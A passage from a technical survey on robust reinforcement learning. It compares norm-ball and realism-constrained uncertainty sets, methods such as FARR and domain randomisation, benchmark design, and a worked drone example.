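
This bound grows quickly as tasks get longer. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $d=0.01$, it allows a loss of 49.5 out of a maximum return of 100. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) derives a related bound for policies reused under new dynamics. That bound requires the old and new dynamics to be weighted combinations of the same features, so it doesn't apply to failures that the features can't represent.

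### Natural variation and deliberate attack

Past data are a better guide to natural variation than to an attacker's behaviour. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, separates deliberate attempts to harm performance from random noise, changes in the machine itself and outside disturbances such as wind.

Suppose a drone's satellite receiver has never been wrong by more than five metres. A confidence region built from its records may cover nearly every natural error, but an attacker who broadcasts false satellite signals might shift the reading by hundreds of metres, slowly enough for the change to look normal. To cover such attacks, the set should depend on which sensors the attacker can reach and what the attacker's equipment can do, rather than on how often such errors occurred before. Physical limits still apply, since the attacker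 can't make a motor exceed its maximum torque. A small norm ball is a reasonable model only if something keeps the attacker's changes small, such as the need to avoid detection.

An attacker can also respond to the policy and choose when to act. An adversary that chooses again at every step may therefore be a realistic model of someone sending false signals, though it is an unrealistic model of a payload's mass.

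Gu and colleagues compared deliberately chosen errors with random ones on a simulated four-legged robot trained with PPO. They gave a large language model the task, the current state and the reward, and let it choose false readings within a fixed range. These readings reduced the return more than uniform random noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500 steps. A policy that tolerates natural errors of a given size may therefore fail against an attacker with the same limits. In other results, Gu and colleagues call Gaussian noise an "attack", so good performance under an "attack" may show only tolerance of ordinary noise.

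### Choosing the size of the set

One way to choose the size of an uncertainty set is to train policies with several sizes and compare them on dynamics not used in training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) advises engineers to measure what they can, vary only the parameters that remain uncertain, and test on the nominal robot and held-out settings. It warns that wider ranges can make movements less precise even on the nominal robot.

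The result depends on how the designer scores the tests. With an $L_1$ ball, the drone flies on if the radius is below 0.12 and aborts if it is larger. Suppose one in ten held-out steps passes the cable, with a crash probability of 0.08, and the rest follow the nominal model. Flying on then averages 9.72 but has a worst value of 9.0, so a small radius scores better on the average and a large one on the worst case. Zhang and colleagues used a compromise when they tested their penalty on model parameters. They set the changed parameter to 20 values, ran 100 episodes at each, and recorded the tenth percentile of the returns.

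If the held-out dynamics come from a simulator that omits the cable, a small radius does better on both scores. Even a few records from the real machine can therefore be more informative than many extra simulated settings. The final test also needs dynamics that the designer didn't use to choose the radius, because the best of several scores is usually partly due to luck.

A designer can instead choose the set's size to achieve a coverage probability, as with the confidence regions described earlier. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) mentions a related method, the scenario approach, which guards against the worst of a random sample of models and gives a probabilistic guarantee. In the simplest case, the designer fixes a policy, draws 59 parameter settings at random and records the lowest expected return. With 95 per cent confidence,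 at least 95 per cent of all settings give that return or more, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Raising the share to 99 per cent takes 299 draws. If the policy is trained on the same draws, the guarantee requires more of them. The guarantee applies only to the distribution that supplied the draws, so if the simulator doesn't model cables, the guarantee doesn't cover systems that have them.

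The size of the set can also depend on how well the policy performs. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls fixed ranges brittle, because narrow ones provide too little variety and wide ones reduce performance. It tests DORAEMON, a method that widens the distribution of parameters as long as the policy succeeds more than half the time. The final width depends on the policy's ability as well as the designer's knowledge, so the distribution may stop widening before it gives much weight to a difficult condition that occurs in the real system.

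### Removing conditions that no policy can handle

Lanier and colleagues use the best achievable return instead of the current policy's success. In their method, Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning (FARR), a parameter setting $\theta$ is feasible if some policy can earn at least $\lambda$ under it:

$$\mathcal{F}^{\lambda}=\left\{\theta\in\Theta:\max_{\pi}U(\pi,\theta)\ge\lambda\right\}.$$

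$\Theta$ contains all the settings that the adversary can choose, and $U(\pi,\theta)$ is the expected return. The designer sets $\lambda$ to the lowest return that a well-adapted policy should earn in deployment. Training heavily penalizes the adversary for choosing infeasible settings, so the designer doesn't have to list the infeasible ones in advance.

The simplest example in the FARR paper is a robot looking for a bowl that could be in any of three cabinets, one of them locked. Failed attempts reduce the robot's reward. In ordinary worst-case training, the adversary puts the bowl in the locked cabinet and the robot learns not to look for it. Under FARR, the adversary puts it in the harder of the two open cabinets, and the robot learns to search.

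FARR keeps a list of policies and a list of settings, and adds to both in each round. It trains a new policy against the most harmful mixture of the settings found so far, then adds three random settings. For each new setting, it trains a separate policy to estimate the best possible return. If that policy hasn't trained for long enough, FARR may reject a difficult but solvable setting, the kind most useful for robust training. Random search also becomes less effective as the number of parameters grows, and Lanier and colleagues name the lack of direct optimisation as a limitation.

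In one experiment, an agent on a small platform surrounded by lava had to find a hidden goal. It lost 1 point for each step without success, for up to 20 steps, and 15 points for entering the lava, even if the goal was there. With ordinary worst-case training, the adversary always put the goal in the lava, and the agent learned to jump in at once to avoid the step penalties. Domain randomisation produced the same behaviour because most possible goals were in the lava. With $\lambda=-10$, FARR excluded those goals, and its agent had the best worst-case return on the remaining ones.

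Lanier and colleagues also let an adversary push three simulated robots with random horizontal forces. Ordinary worst-case training failed because the adversary chose forces that no policy could withstand. Policies trained with FARR handled the feasible forces, while domain randomisation and a regret-based method did well only at some values of $\lambda$. The test measured the worst return over the same feasible set that FARR trains for, which favoured FARR. They found this set by training policies on 121 force settings with seven random seeds each. This took 847 training runs per robot, and the approach would be impractical with many parameters.

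A feasible condition can also be implausible. For the drone, a model that gives an impossible one-step crash a probability of 0.1 is feasible at $\lambda=9$, because aborting still earns 9.2. The real cable gives the same best return, so no $\lambda$ can exclude the crash and keep the cable. FARR is more useful for removing hopeless conditions than for identifying realistic ones. SaFeR's rule that a collision must be avoidable serves a similar purpose in traffic and has the same weakness.

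### A fair comparison of the two kinds of set

A study that compares a ball with a realism-constrained set should change only the set. Both versions need the same learning algorithm, the same amount of training data, equally thorough searches for the worst case and equal tuning, with the same number of sizes tried for each. A radius of 0.2 and a mass range of 20 per cent have no common scale, so comparing one size of each shows little. It is better to plot worst-case return against nominal return over all the sizes. One set is clearly better if it gives a higher worst-case return at every nominal return.

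The test dynamics should come from neither set. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built on MuJoCo, shows that the choice of test dynamics can reverse a ranking. It compares RARL with NR-MDP, a method in which the adversary interferes with the agent's actions. On HalfCheetah, when each policy faced the adversary from its own training, NR-MDP earned 10,990 and RARL earned −74. When both faced the same grid of masses and friction coefficients, RARL had the higher worst-case score (0.13, compared with −0.10 for NR-MDP). Zouitine and colleagues caution against ranking the methods by the first comparison, because the methods trained on different sets.

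Better sources of test dynamics include measurements from a real machine, recorded faults and a second simulator with a different contact model. The study should report nominal, average and worst-case returns, since a policy can improve one while worsening another. It should also increase the disturbances until both policies fail, and include faults that neither set describes, such as delays or a broken motor. These tests show whether performance declines gradually or collapses at the edge of the set.

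The size of a change is a poor measure of how much it harms a policy. Chen and colleagues tested a policy that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13 per cent but cut the policy's performance to a third of its normal level. Changes in brightness altered the same images about seven times as much and had almost no effect. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that benchmark difficulty labels do not correspond to the same degree of change in every environment. It also reports unscaled scores alongside percentage losses, because a policy that loses a smaller share of its return may still have the lower return.

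### What the benchmarks allow

None of these benchmarks includes this comparison. RRLS has two default sets for each of its six robots. One varies up to three physical parameters, and the other applies bounded forces to the body. Its standard test uses a regular grid from the parameter set, so methods trained on that set are tested on familiar dynamics. Training on forces and testing on parameters would make the test more independent. Neither set is a ball around transition probabilities, so a researcher would still have to add one.

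Robust Gymnasium has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and dynamics, alone or together. Users can apply disturbances throughout training or only in the final test, so the software could support a fair comparison. The published tests of robust methods apply disturbances during both training and testing, so they measure learning under disturbance more than performance under unfamiliar dynamics. Gu and colleagues also usually report return in the deployment environment rather than the worst return across several environments.

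RobustRLlib tests frozen policies on a shared set of changes, with five training seeds and 20 episodes per condition. This makes the tests more comparable, but the results can't isolate the effect of the uncertainty set because the methods also differ in algorithm, training data, training procedure and budget. Methods did not reliably perform best under the kind of disturbance they were designed for, which suggests that these other differences matter a great deal.

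Measuring only return can also miss unsafe behaviour. In a simulated drawer-opening task in RobustRLlib, a policy trained with domain randomisation matched the 99.6 per cent performance of SPiDR, a method with safety constraints. But SPiDR stayed within the limits on joint movement in 84 per cent of its episodes, and the domain-randomised policy did so in none.

No published hardware study seems to compare the two kinds of set directly. The Unitree A1 experiment described earlier compared an adaptive set with no set at all. A hardware comparison would need about 140 flights per policy to distinguish a crash rate of 5 per cent from one of 15 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level and with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

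### Mixed sets

A designer may not have to choose between a ball and a plausible set. One proposal is to start with a core $\mathcal{C}_{s,a}$ of plausible distributions and allow a small probability $\rho$ of anything else:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a}=\left\{(1-\rho)p+\rho q\;:\;p\in\mathcal{C}_{s,a},\;q\in\Delta(\mathcal{S})\right\}.$$

The core represents known variation, while $\rho$ allows for failures that the designer hasn't thought of. If the drone's core has a worst case of 9.6, the mixed set's worst case is $9.6(1-\rho)$, and the drone flies on if $\rho$ is below about 0.042. The log of 100 steps without a crash gave a posterior bound of 0.029 on the crash probability. Setting $\rho$ to this bound gives a worst case of 9.32, so the drone can allow for an unseen crash without aborting everywhere. It would still fly into the cable, where the crash probability is 0.08.

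If $\rho$ is the same everywhere, the addition has the same drawback as ordinary contamination and doesn't identify which places the drone should avoid. A more useful version might increase $\rho$ where recorded flights differ from the simulator's predictions, or where the simulator's designers know their model is weak. Both versions are untested proposals here, and the second needs records from the places where the simulator is wrong.

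*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* builds its uncertainty set from an ensemble of simulators with a KL budget. This mixture did well in the drone tests described earlier, but if all the simulators omit the cable, the uncertainty set omits it too.

Another option is to keep the set narrow and check for signs that the real system lies outside it. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* proposes a test before deployment, in which several networks estimate the policy's return from data that represent real operation. The robot may use the policy only if the estimates are close enough to each other. This avoids the performance lost by acting cautiously in every state, but networks trained on the same faulty simulator may all produce the same wrong estimate.
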